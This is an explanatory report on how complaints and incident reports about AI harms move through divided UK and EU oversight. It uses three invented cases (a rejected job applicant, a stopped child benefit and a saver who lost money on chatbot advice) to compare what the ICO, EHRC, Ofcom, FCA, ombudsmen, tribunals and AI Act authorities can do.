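# Complaints and Incident Reports about AI Harms When Oversight Is Divided among Regulators

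## How AI oversight is divided and what complaints and incident reports are for

Employers use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to sort job applications, government departments use them to check benefit claims, and people ask chatbots what to do with their savings. When such a system harms somebody, that person can complain, first to the organisation that used it and then perhaps to a public body or a court. Companies and anyone else who knows of the event can also report it to a body that collects such reports so that others can learn from them. There is no single obvious body to contact for either a complaint or a report. At least 13 regulators in the United Kingdom have remits that involve AI, and none of them deals only with AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The European Union has a single law for AI, the AI Act, but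 leaves much of the enforcement to national authorities.

Britain divides AI oversight deliberately. In March 2023 the Conservative government proposed that existing regulators should deal with AI within their own remits, and the Labour government that followed kept them in that role, according to *AI regulation in the UK* by the law firm Bird & Bird. But the Conservatives had expected regulators to use their enforcement powers on AI, whereas Labour's plan encourages them to promote AI.

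### Sectors and kinds of wrong

A regulator is a public body that enforces rules on organisations. Some British regulators cover one sector. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial firms, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates medicines and medical devices, and Ofcom regulates communications, including post, broadcasting, telecoms and online safety. Others deal with one kind of wrong in any sector. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) deals with discrimination, and the Competition and Markets Authority enforces consumer law and also oversees mergers and monopolies.

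The boundaries work differently in the two groups. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), the record of a parliamentary hearing, three regulators explain theirs. William Malcolm of the ICO called his office a "whole-economy regulator". Its remit is limited to personal data but covers them in any setting, from the training of a model to the health app on somebody's phone. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom described a two-step test under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom asks whether a service is one of three types (a platform where users share content, a search service or a pornography provider), and then whether the harm is on a list that Parliament wrote. The Act does not cover a harm that fails either step, regardless of its severity.

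The regulators' remits overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. Ofcom's investigation of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, partly concerns whether X took proper account of privacy, which is also in the ICO's remit. When the chair asked Breeze whether anything fell between the three regulators in the room, he replied that nothing immediately sprang to mind. Later in the session, a member asked about misleading AI-generated content that breaks no law. Breeze answered that Ofcom has no power over it unless it harms children in one of the ways the Act lists, and that he knew of no other British organisation with power over it.

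The Joint Committee on Human Rights found, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), that the UK's law on AI is patchy and that nobody co-ordinates the many regulators involved, so some people whom AI harms cannot get redress. Defenders of divided oversight say that the risks of AI depend on where people use it, and that a sector's regulator knows the sector. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, told the committee that AI "is not one thing". She said that live facial recognition and a general-purpose chatbot raise different problems, and that healthcare already has strong regulators while social security does not. Computer Weekly quotes another witness, Michael Birtwistle, as saying that AI is regulated in the UK "but only incidentally and not well". The government owed the committee a reply by 14 November 2026 but had published none by 1 December, according to Open Rights Group's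 *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

### One system in many hands

Oversight was divided among regulators long before AI, and people already had to work out which office should handle a complaint. AI makes this harder because the organisation that makes a system is often not the one that uses it, and the same system may be used in a dozen sectors at once.

The AI Act defines the parties in what the European Commission publishes as *Article 3*. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. Between them there may be a downstream provider, which builds a product around a model, often one from another company. The person the system scores, flags or advises may be none of these. Three invented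 cases show how much the relationships between the parties can vary.

**Case A.** An applicant sends a CV to a large employer and receives a standard rejection. A CV-screening tool had scored the application below the employer's cut-off, and no person read it. The software company that developed the tool sells it to many employers in different industries.

**Case B.** A parent receives a monthly benefit for a child. An automated match between the benefit records and another public body's data wrongly indicates that the family has moved abroad, and the payments stop.

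**Case C.** A saver asks a general-purpose chatbot where to invest £10,000. The saver follows the advice and loses most of the money.

In case A the software company is the provider and each employer is a deployer. If the tool marks down CVs with a gap for childcare, say, it will do so for a hospital, a bank and a supermarket alike, and each of them will see only its own applicants. The government department in case B is the deployer and may have built the match itself, which would make it the provider as well. There is also some doubt whether case B involves AI at all. Under the Act an AI system infers from its input how to produce an output, and a program that compares two lists by fixed rules may infer nothing. The parent's rent is due either way. (Stephenson gave the committee a real example close to this one: the tax authority, HMRC, tried to find child benefit claimants who had left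 the country, and in 63% of the cases they had not permanently left.)

Case C differs from the others because no bank or adviser stands between the saver and the provider, and the saver, who is using the chatbot privately, is not a deployer. The product's sector also depends on what each user asks, since the same chatbot may give medical advice to one user and legal advice to the next. Breeze described "edge cases" of this sort at the limits of Ofcom's remit, and mentioned the difficulty of telling a companion chatbot from a therapy chatbot. Bird & Bird say that foundation models, the large models on which companies build many different products, cross every sector, but add that this matters less if the regulators' main job is to promote AI.

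British law applies primarily when an organisation puts an AI system to use, which leaves responsibility with users rather than designers, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The committee also objects that powerful developers can pass liability down to deployers who have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot a fault. ICO audits of companies that make AI recruitment tools give some support to this objection. Data protection law distinguishes a controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, who only follows a controller's instructions and has lighter duties. Bird & Bird report that several of the companies had wrongly classed themselves as processors and had relied on vague contracts to avoid their responsibilities. Some of the tools let recruiters filter candidates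 by protected characteristics, or guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity. The companies accepted all of the ICO's roughly 300 recommendations. But the audits were voluntary, and the vendors that agreed to them are perhaps not those of most concern.

### Complaints, incident reports and redress

A complaint is a statement by an affected person, or by someone acting for them, that they were wronged and want it put right. Complaint handlers often use looser definitions. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Definitions*, for instance, defines a complaint as any expression of dissatisfaction that requires a response. Even under the stricter definition, a complainant need not know what went wrong. If the applicant in case A complains of an unfair rejection without suspecting that software was involved, that is still a complaint about an AI harm.

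An incident report records an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, so that others can act or learn from it. A company, a user, a victim or a bystander may file one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists its uses as improving systems so that a harm does not recur, noticing new risks, checking whether safety measures work, and pricing insurance. The list does not include getting a victim's money back, and a victim who files a report is not, by doing so, asking for anything.

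Schemes differ in how severe an event must be to count as an incident. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) count any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. They call an event that could plausibly lead to one of these outcomes an "AI hazard", which would include a near miss, where harm could have followed but did not. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers similar outcomes, but harm to a person's health or to property must be serious, and disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible.

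Redress means putting a wrong right for the person who suffered it, by correcting a record, retaking a decision, apologising or paying compensation. Compensation makes sense in case C, where the loss is a sum in pounds even if the chatbot was free to use. *Better Redress for the Digital Age*, by the former think tank Doteveryone, argued that compensation makes little sense for online harms because so many online services are free, and that good redress should be about process instead. That argument may hold for a deleted account or an abusive post.

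### What each body can give

People who complain to a regulator often hope for more than it can offer. The ICO's *Outcomes of complaints* explains that the ICO may find that the organisation did nothing wrong, or may simply log the complaint. It may also tell the organisation to do more, such as hand over the person's data or correct it, and it may recommend better practices. The ICO reserves regulatory action for the most serious cases and tells complainants that theirs is unlikely to lead to any. It cannot award compensation or make anyone apologise. It keeps a record of every complaint, which helps it build up a picture of how well an organisation follows the law.

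In finance, Parliament gave the supervision of firms to the FCA and individual complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service. An ombudsman is an independent body that investigates or decides individual complaints free of charge, outside the courts. This one can also order redress, which not every ombudsman can do. The FCA does not investigate a customer's own complaint against a firm, according to a decision by the Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner (2025), who handles complaints about the financial regulators themselves. In another decision, the Commissioner (2025) noted that the FCA may still look into a firm because of what customers tell it. But FCA supervisors decide in confidence what to do about a suspected breach, and only a formal decision against a firm becomes public (Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner, 2019), so a customer whose letter prompted an inquiry may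 never hear of it.

A court or tribunal can bind the losing side. If an employment tribunal finds unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, it can declare the parties' rights, order the employer to pay compensation, and recommend steps for the employer to take within a set time. But those steps are meant to reduce the effect on the complainant, and the next applicant has to bring a new case. Cost is another obstacle. Stephenson told the committee about an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because the facial recognition software, which was worse at recognising black faces, did not recognise him. The driver found it very hard to find any way to put this right short of going to court, which he could not have afforded without the EHRC's support.

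### When a quiet settlement helps one person only

A complaint can lead to redress for the person who was harmed and to learning that helps others whom the same system may reach. Paula Sussex, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, would like complaints to serve both purposes more often. In *Complaints are a gift*, Sussex (2026) urges senior civil servants to read complaints alongside their risk registers, because complaints can sometimes give early warning of a failure and often reveal its root cause. She argues from experience, and her office depends on departments taking complaints seriously. The article gives no example of a disaster that complaints averted. Her reasoning is sound enough, but it depends on somebody being able to see the complaints.

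Suppose that the applicant in case A suspects discrimination and threatens to bring a claim. The employer cannot easily explain the score, and fighting the claim would cost more than settling it. It offers to pay a few thousand pounds and read the CV properly if the applicant tells nobody. The applicant would be sensible to accept. Such a settlement can be proper, and the ICO itself tells people that they may not have to sue for compensation because the organisation may agree to pay. But no tribunal will publish a finding, no regulator will have a complaint to log, and the company that sells the tool may never hear that anything was wrong. If 200 employers use the tool and each settles one such claim a year, each employer knows only about its own claim and nobody knows that there were 200.

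Neither side has much reason to behave differently. The applicant gets what they wanted, and the employer gets some protection against other applicants with the same grievance. These settlements leave few traces, so it is hard to say how common they are.

The parties to a settlement could keep the sum and the name confidential while the employer reports the fault to the vendor or to a body that collects incident reports. Few employers are likely to volunteer for that if the report might lead to more claims. Conversely, the vendor might discover the fault, report it as an incident and correct the tool, so that later applicants get a fair reading. The people the old version turned down would still have no job and no explanation, and most of them would not know they had anything to complain about.

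## What has to happen before a harm becomes a complaint

A CV-screening tool can wrongly reject thousands of people without anyone complaining. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) describes how this happens, dividing the path from an injury to a dispute into naming, blaming and claiming. In naming, a person concludes that an experience has harmed them. In blaming, they hold somebody else at fault and believe that something could be done about it, which turns the injury into a grievance. In claiming, they take the grievance to whoever seems responsible and ask for a remedy. A dispute begins when that party refuses, offers less, or delays so long that the claimant takes the delay as a refusal.

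Their example is asbestosis. Shipyard workers who installed insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years on the job. They could blame the employer or the insulation manufacturer, and claim compensation, only once they came to see this as a problem.

With AI there is often another step between naming and blaming, because the person has to learn that an automated system was involved. The full sequence is to notice the harm, learn about the system, blame an identifiable organisation, decide that complaining is worthwhile, complain to that organisation, and take the matter further if the reply is unsatisfactory. People do not always follow this order. The parent in case B, whose child benefit stopped, might complain first and learn about the data match from the reply.

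### Noticing the harm

The parent notices at once, because the money stops. The saver in case C also notices the loss, but may blame the market or a foolish decision. The job applicant in case A, much like the shipyard workers, may not notice the harm, because most applications fail, a standard rejection looks the same whether or not the tool was fair, and the applicant cannot see who got an interview.

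Felstiner and colleagues thought that naming might matter more than any later step, and that most would-be disputes end early. They explained that this is hard to prove because a researcher who asks shipyard workers about their symptoms may cause them to notice the illness. Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981), in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, added that many injuries nobody perceives can never enter the record. Surveys of complaints therefore start with people who already know they have a problem.

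Documents can sometimes reveal harms that no one has complained about. Felstiner and colleagues suggested that a researcher could find house buyers with unfair loans by reading the loan contracts. Similarly, an auditor with access to the scores in case A could look for wrongly rejected applicants.

### Learning about an automated decision in the UK

The British rules on automated decisions changed on 5 February 2026, when most of the relevant section of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* came into force. It added Articles 22A to 22D to the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. The old rule generally barred organisations from making significant decisions about people by automated means alone, with narrow exceptions. The new rule generally allows such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, but keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Erskine-Fox's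 *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this change and notes that it is not retroactive.

While the Act was still a bill, the legal charity Public Law Project objected that it would remove people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement, except where the decisions used sensitive data. The charity also thought the government was missing a chance to improve the safeguards. Those safeguards now matter more because the law permits more of the decisions they apply to.

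The safeguards apply if no human was meaningfully involved in a decision and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The organisation must then give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, get a human to intervene, and contest the outcome. The information matters most for whether a harm becomes a complaint, because people are unlikely to contest a decision that they do not know a machine made.

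The ICO (2026) consulted until 29 May on draft guidance about the new rules. According to the ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026), an organisation must tell people about automated decision-making when it first collects their data, when they ask for a copy of their data, and when it makes the decision. The last notice is the most useful to somebody who suspects nothing, because the first comes before any harm has happened and the second comes only if the person asks for their data.

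Under the ICO's draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), an organisation's notice must explain the particular outcome, not just repeat a general description of how the system works. The organisation must also tell the person how to challenge the decision when it gives the decision. Someone turned down by a lender might need to know what data the system used, what period the data covered and what risk factors the system identified. If the employer in case A followed this guidance, it would take the applicant through the first three steps in one letter, by explaining that software had scored the CV, which factors had counted (a gap in employment, say) and how to ask for a person to read it.

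The notice requirement's weak point is that the employer has to recognise that it is making an automated decision. The ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*. It concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions without all the safeguards the law requires, and that employers must do more to inform candidates. The employers volunteered to talk, and the ICO did not audit them, so the evidence cannot show how common the problem is. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley's account of the findings, one cause is that many organisations believed they had a human "in the loop" when that person's involvement was not meaningful. An employer who makes this mistake will not send the notice, and the applicant will have no reason to suspect one was due.

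Even under a correct reading of the law, many people are not owed an explanation. If a recruiter gives real thought to each score before rejecting a candidate, the decision is not solely automated, so the duty to explain it does not apply, however much the score influenced the recruiter. Case B, with its fixed rules, may not involve a solely automated decision either, because the program may only be carrying out a decision that an official made when writing the rules.

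### The European right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers some of the decisions that the British rules leave out. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives a person the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer decides on the basis of the system's output, so it can apply even if a human made the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

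In other ways the right is narrower than the British one. It covers only high-risk systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, and excludes those in critical infrastructure. The list includes software that filters job applications and systems that authorities use to decide on benefits. The right would not help the saver in case C, because a chatbot that gives advice has not made a decision about anybody. The person also has to ask for the explanation, which is difficult for somebody who does not know a system was involved. Article 26 addresses this by separately requiring deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

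Neither provision is of much use yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It left the wording of Article 86 alone but postponed much of what the article relies on. Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the duty in Article 26, will apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it may have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But it is hard to see how anybody could use a right about high-risk systems before the rules that define them apply, so the practical date is 2 December 2027.

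### Finding somebody to blame

Both the British and the European rights direct people to the organisation that used the system. The applicant in case A can therefore complain and hold the employer responsible without learning which company made the software. But the applicant would not have enough information to discover that three other employers used the same tool and rejected the same CV for the same reason.

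In case B the error may be in another public body's records. The ICO's draft guidance would help here if the rules apply, because under it organisations should disclose whether third-party data influenced the decision. The saver in case C knows that the advice came from a chatbot and which company runs it, but needs a reason to think that the company was at fault, and not the saver.

### Deciding whether to complain

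The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reports in *Public service markets* (2015) that about 10.6 million users across the UK, or one in five, had a problem with a public service in 2014. These figures concern public services in general, not AI. Around half of those with a problem complained. The two most common reasons for not complaining were that it would not be worth the effort (35%) and that nothing could be done (35%). By Felstiner and colleagues' definition, people who think that nothing can be done have not reached the grievance stage.

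In health and social care, one in four people who saw or experienced poor care but did not complain didn't know whom to complain to. Even among those who did complain about health and care, 47% had found it hard to find out how.

The newer *Consumer Detriment Survey 2024* (Addario, Beardsworth and colleagues, 2025), produced for the Competition and Markets Authority, gives a more encouraging picture of private purchases. It covers problems that consumers reported having with goods and services over the 12 months to April or May 2024. Consumers took action in 78% of incidents, but "action" includes writing an online review or asking a friend for help. They contacted the seller in 75% of the incidents where they acted, or about 59% of all incidents. That is not far from the National Audit Office's half, although the National Audit Office counted people rather than incidents.

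The reasons for doing nothing also differed. In 27% of the incidents where consumers took no action, they thought the problem was not serious enough, and in 21% they expected a complaint to fail. Only 6% of these incidents involved confusion about how to complain, perhaps because shoppers usually know which shop to go back to. The median product value was £189 when people expected to fail and £30 when they thought the problem was too minor.

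Addario and colleagues also found that people in financial difficulty and people with long-term health conditions were less likely to act. Many people who depend on benefits are in one of these groups, so a faulty benefits system may be particularly likely to harm people who will not complain about it.

### Complaining, and going further

People usually have to complain to the organisation first. The 2025 Act created a legal duty to handle data protection complaints, and Kennedys' *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* reports that organisations had to have a process in place by June 2026. The ICO's draft guidance gives organisations one month to deal with a challenge to an automated decision, which they can extend by two months if the request is complex. The human who reviews the decision must have the authority to change it. The ICO adds that if reviewers regularly overturn decisions, the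 system may be at fault, so an organisation that counts overturned decisions could discover a problem from its own complaints.

Complaining to a seller often works. In the 2024 survey, sellers did something about the problem in 90% of the incidents where the consumer acted, compared with 42% where the consumer did not. Overall, 52% of incidents ended with consumers getting what they asked for, or some compensation without having asked. Consumers rarely went further, using an ombudsman or another dispute resolution service in 5% of the incidents where they acted and taking legal action in 1%.

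The National Audit Office found that escalating a complaint about public services was slow and confusing. Around a third of the people who contacted an ombudsman went to the wrong organisation first. Of the people who took a complaint to the Local Government Ombudsman, which covers English councils and care providers, 36% had already spent more than a year trying to resolve it. An investigation then took another four months on average. In the social care cases the auditors examined, some complainants had died before they could benefit. A few kinds of complaint, including those about academies (state schools that councils do not run), had no independent route.

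Only 31% of people who complained about public services were satisfied with the outcome. Many of the rest doubted that anyone had taken their complaint into account, or never heard what happened afterwards. People were substantially more satisfied with the ombudsmen's performance, so much of the frustration probably comes from the stages before an ombudsman gets involved. Financial redress was modest. Of the 691 complaints the Local Government Ombudsman upheld in 2014, more than 80% involved less than £500.

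### What happens to 1,000 people

Nobody has followed a group of people harmed by AI through all these steps, but a rough calculation can show how the losses build up. Two of the rates below are invented, and the other two come from the National Audit Office's figures for public services in 2014, which may not hold for AI.

| Step | Share who get through | Origin of the rate | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
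| Suffer a harm | – | Starting point | 1,000 |
| Learn that AI was involved | 30% | Invented | 300 |
| Complain to the organisation | Half | National Audit Office | 150 |
| Go beyond the organisation | A fifth | Invented | 30 |
| Choose the right body first | Two thirds | National Audit Office | 20 |

Twenty people reach the right body on their first attempt. If every wrong body referred the complaints it received to the right one, and none were lost on the way, the number would rise to 30.

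The largest loss comes at the start, where 700 people, or 70%, never learn that AI was involved. A larger share, four fifths of the 150 complainants, go no further than the organisation, but some of them stop because they got what they wanted. If the organisation satisfies half of the 150, a share close to the 52% in the consumer survey, 75 people still have a reason to go on and 30 of them do. The loss at that step is then 60%.

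The invented figure of one fifth may well be too high. If it were 5%, as in the consumer survey, only seven or eight people would go beyond the organisation, and five would choose the right body first. But most of the incidents in that survey were minor, and someone who has lost a job or a benefit has more reason to persist.

If all 1,000 people learned about the AI system and nothing else changed, about 67 would reach the right body first, compared with 30 under perfect referral. The figure of 67 is probably too high, because people who find out today may be those who were already suspicious enough to ask, and people who learn from a standard letter may be less inclined to complain. Even so, the comparison supports Felstiner and colleagues' suspicion that reforms to improve access to justice tend to help at the last stage, and so give a further advantage to those who have already got that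 far. The ten people whom perfect referral would help have all noticed a harm, learned its cause, complained once and decided to carry on.

The calculation also leaves out people who complain without knowing that AI was involved. If half of the 700 did so, organisations would receive 350 such complaints, more than twice the 150 from people who knew. Some would succeed, since an employer can reread a CV without working out why the tool rejected it. But the employer would probably file them as ordinary recruitment complaints, so anyone counting complaints about AI would miss them.

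## Which authority can act on a complaint in the United Kingdom and the European Union

Someone who wants to take a complaint about an AI system beyond the organisation that used it has to work out which body to send it to. *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, a paper on remedies for AI harms, treats this choice as the second of four steps to redress, after starting the process and before collecting evidence and getting a decision. Choosing the wrong body wastes time, and even the right one may be unable to give the person what they want. The main British bodies differ in whether they settle individual complaints and in what they can order.

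| Body | Does it settle individual complaints? | What can it order? | Can it award compensation? | Where might the person go next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | It considers them, if they concern personal data | Compliance with data protection law, and fines | No | A court |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) | No, but it supports some court cases | An end to unlawful discrimination, after an investigation | No | An advice line, then a tribunal or court |
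| Ofcom, for online safety | No, but it uses them as evidence | Compliance with the Online Safety Act, and fines | No | The online service itself |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | No, but it uses them as evidence | Restrictions, fines, and redress schemes for groups of customers | Not on a single complaint | Financial Ombudsman Service |
| Financial Ombudsman Service | Yes, about the firms it covers | Payment or other steps, binding if the customer accepts | Yes | A court, if the customer rejects the decision |
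| Employment tribunal | Yes, as a legal claim | A declaration of rights and payment | Yes | An appeal on a point of law |
| Social security tribunal | Yes, as an appeal | A new decision on the benefit | Only the benefit owed | An appeal on a point of law |
| Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman | Yes, but an MP must refer complaints about departments | Nothing, because it makes recommendations | It can recommend it | Judicial review |

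### Case A: the rejected job applicant

The applicant in case A, whose CV a screening tool scored below the cut-off, could complain to the ICO that the employer made a solely automated decision without the safeguards the law requires. If the ICO agrees, it may tell the employer to explain the decision or have a person review it, but it cannot decide that the applicant deserved an interview.

A complaint to the ICO is unlikely to lead to a formal order. Open Rights Group's *DUA Bill* reports that in 2021–22 the ICO received more than 40,000 complaints from individuals and served no enforcement notices under the GDPR. These figures are old and leave out organisations that put something right after an informal letter. The group was also campaigning to limit the ICO's use of reprimands.

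The EHRC does not settle individual complaints. Most people who think an employer discriminated against them start with the Equality Advisory and Support Service, a helpline that can advise them but cannot decide their complaint. The EHRC can investigate employers and support court cases, as it did for the Uber Eats driver whom the facial recognition software failed to recognise. Stephenson, its chair, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that when the EHRC finds potentially discriminatory outcomes, it can examine the data behind the system. That would help the applicant a great deal, but the EHRC has to choose its cases. Stephenson said it was short of capacity more than powers. Its budget has been £17.1 million since 2012, apart from a small increase expected for 2026–27. She described this as a 35% cut over ten years, while the EHRC took on new work such as gender pay gap reporting.

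To seek compensation, the applicant would have to notify Acas, the public conciliation service, and then go to an employment tribunal. The time limit for discrimination claims has long been three months, although the Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for six. If the tool marks applicants down for childcare gaps, a woman could argue indirect discrimination, where a rule applied to everybody puts women at a disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it. To support her claim, she would want to know how many men and women fell below the cut-off, figures that the employer or the software company holds.

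If the tool marked the CV down for its two-column layout, however, she would probably have no claim, because layout has nothing to do with sex, race or any other characteristic that the Equality Act protects. Unfair dismissal law does not help either, since it protects people who already have the job. No ombudsman covers recruitment by private employers, and neither Ofcom nor the FCA would take up a complaint about shortlisting, even if the employer were a broadcaster or a bank.

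### Case B: the stopped benefit

The parent in case B has a clearer route. A claimant whose benefit stops can normally ask the department to reconsider and then appeal to the social security tribunal. The tribunal decides whether the family was entitled to the money. It can restore the payments with arrears even if nobody establishes how the data match went wrong. But it does not compensate the parent for a late-rent charge or order the department to repair the match.

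For that reason the parent may also need the ICO, which can tell an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data. Stephenson said that HMRC's search for child benefit claimants who had left the country went wrong partly because of its travel data. Some people might have come home over the land border from the Republic of Ireland, and others had never taken the flight. A parent who wins an appeal could lose the benefit again at the next data match if the wrong record isn't corrected.

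A complaint about how the department treated the family goes first through the department's own process. The parent can then ask an MP to refer it to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman. HMRC complaints have an extra stage, the Adjudicator's Office. The ombudsman can recommend an apology or a payment for distress, but generally does not investigate a decision that the person could have taken to a tribunal. A parent who wants the money back, the record corrected and an apology may therefore have three cases open at once.

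The EHRC again has a remit but offers no complaints service that the parent could use. The Human Rights Act applies to public bodies but not to private companies, so the parent may have a legal argument that the applicant in case A would not have against a private employer, though the parent would have to go to court to use it. Ofcom and the FCA have no role.

### Case C: the saver and the chatbot

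The saver in case C, who lost most of £10,000 on a chatbot's advice, probably could not take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The service broadly covers firms that the FCA authorises, and the company behind a general-purpose chatbot is not usually one of them. If the same chatbot had given the same advice in a bank's app, the saver could have asked the ombudsman for a binding award.

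The FCA may have more scope to act than the ombudsman. Advising somebody to buy a particular investment can be a regulated activity, and a business that carries on a regulated activity in the UK without authorisation commits an offence. The FCA can investigate and ask a court to make the business repay people. But it is arguable whether a general-purpose chatbot gives advice in this legal sense, and the FCA would be unlikely to pursue that question for one saver. According to the law firm HFW's *AI in financial services*, the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded in January 2026 that the financial regulators, including the FCA, were not "doing enough" about the risks of AI.

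The other regulators can do less. Under the Online Safety Act, a chatbot that talks to one user at a time is not a platform where users share content, although it might count as a search service if it searches the web. Even then, the Act does not cover investment advice that is poor but not fraudulent. The ICO could act only if the company misused the saver's personal data, and the EHRC only if there were a sign of discrimination. The Competition and Markets Authority could act if the company made misleading claims about the chatbot's reliability. It can order a business to offer redress to consumers, but it does not settle individual complaints.

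The saver's remaining option is to go to court. In England and Wales, the small claims procedure generally takes claims of up to £10,000, and this claim is within that limit. The saver would still have to show that the company owed a duty of care over the advice and breached it, probably despite terms of use that tell people not to rely on the chatbot for financial decisions.

### Are there gaps?

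Andrew Breeze of Ofcom said that he could not immediately think of anything outside the remits of all three regulators at the hearing, pointing out that the ICO and the EHRC work across the whole economy. In the same answer he named AI chatbots and image generators as new activities that do not fall squarely within the online safety rules. William Malcolm of the ICO said that his office has the powers it needs to the extent that a harm relates to personal data, and accepted that there are open questions about foundation models. Case C falls largely outside all three remits, and the FCA, which comes closest to covering it, was not at the hearing.

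The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, sees larger gaps, pointing to recruitment, employment and much of the public sector. Michael Birtwistle of the institute told the committee in October 2025 that there were "big gaps" in coverage, Computer Weekly reported. The Equality Act and data protection law apply in all of these areas, but no regulator has the job of monitoring how employers choose staff in the way that the FCA monitors how banks treat customers. The Fair Work Agency, which began work in April 2026, enforces rules on matters such as the minimum wage, but not on whether employers shortlist fairly. The ICO's voluntary audits of recruitment software show that an economy-wide regulator can cover recruitment when it makes it a priority.

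The institute has held this view for some time. In 2023 it commissioned a legal analysis from AWO, a data rights firm, which found that the UK GDPR and the Equality Act often failed to give people a workable way to seek redress for AI harms. The analysis is now mainly of historical interest because the rules on automated decisions changed in February 2026.

Ministers hold that existing law applies to AI. The minister for AI told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that the law on liability does not distinguish between AI and other statistical methods, according to a transcript published by UK Parliament. On this view, the public sector needs to build the capability to apply that law. The minister added that the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies advanced models, complements the regulators by examining models before release.

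The Joint Committee on Human Rights rejected most of this in September 2026. Its press notice says that developers deal with the AI Security Institute voluntarily and that the institute has no statutory power. Regulators cannot test a system before its release or block one that poses an unacceptable risk. Stephenson and Malcolm had confirmed that neither of their bodies can veto a new AI product. The committee attributed the gaps in the law to rules that each address one sector or one harm.

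The committee found that people struggle to obtain remedies because they do not know enough about how organisations use AI in decisions and lack effective ways to challenge those decisions. It wants one body to act as a central point of contact for concerns about AI. The full report has 59 numbered findings, of which 20 are recommendations to the government (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The findings rest mostly on testimony from more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. This is good evidence of how lawyers, campaigners, companies and regulators see the system, but a weaker guide to how many people go without redress.

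The Joint Committee on Human Rights also lists regulators' resources and technical expertise among the problems with existing protections. The shortage varies by regulator. Breeze said that Ofcom had the resources to keep up and employed around 100 technology experts and 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, although it has an estimated 150,000 online services to regulate. Malcolm said that the ICO could always do more with more resources. The EHRC, the regulator most relevant to case A, has the strongest grounds for saying it lacks resources, because its budget is frozen.

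The ICO, Ofcom, the FCA and the Competition and Markets Authority co-ordinate to some extent through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The EHRC has worked with the forum but is not a member. Breeze thought four members was about right, because a larger group is harder to co-ordinate. He described the forum's main activities as sharing knowledge, helping companies understand their obligations and holding events. None of these activities gives the saver in case C a place to complain.

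Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a gap. Few AI harms fall outside every regulator's remit, although misleading content that breaks no law may be one. Much more often, a harm falls within some regulator's remit, but no body will both decide the individual's complaint and order redress. The applicant with the two-column CV and the saver are both in this position. A second parliamentary committee has since reached a similar view in a report mainly on the safety of the most advanced AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) names liability and redress as one of ten gaps.

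### Complaints under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has its own complaint route, but it also divides enforcement among authorities. Article 70 requires each member state to name at least one market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act on AI systems. Many states have reason to name several, because the Act generally assigns banks' high-risk systems to financial supervisors and some police and border systems to data protection authorities. One authority must serve as the country's single point of contact, and the state must publish its contact details. Article 70 does not require this contact point to accept any complaint and pass it to the competent authority, as a single entry point would.

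Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act can complain to the relevant market surveillance authority. The complainant does not have to be the person harmed, so a charity or trade union could complain about the tool in case A without first finding a rejected applicant. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures. If it finds a breach, it can make the company correct the system or take it off the market, which would protect everyone the system might affect later.

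The article does not guarantee the complainant an investigation, a decision or a deadline. It provides no compensation, and no appeal if the authority does nothing. National law may add some of these. Any fine goes into public funds.

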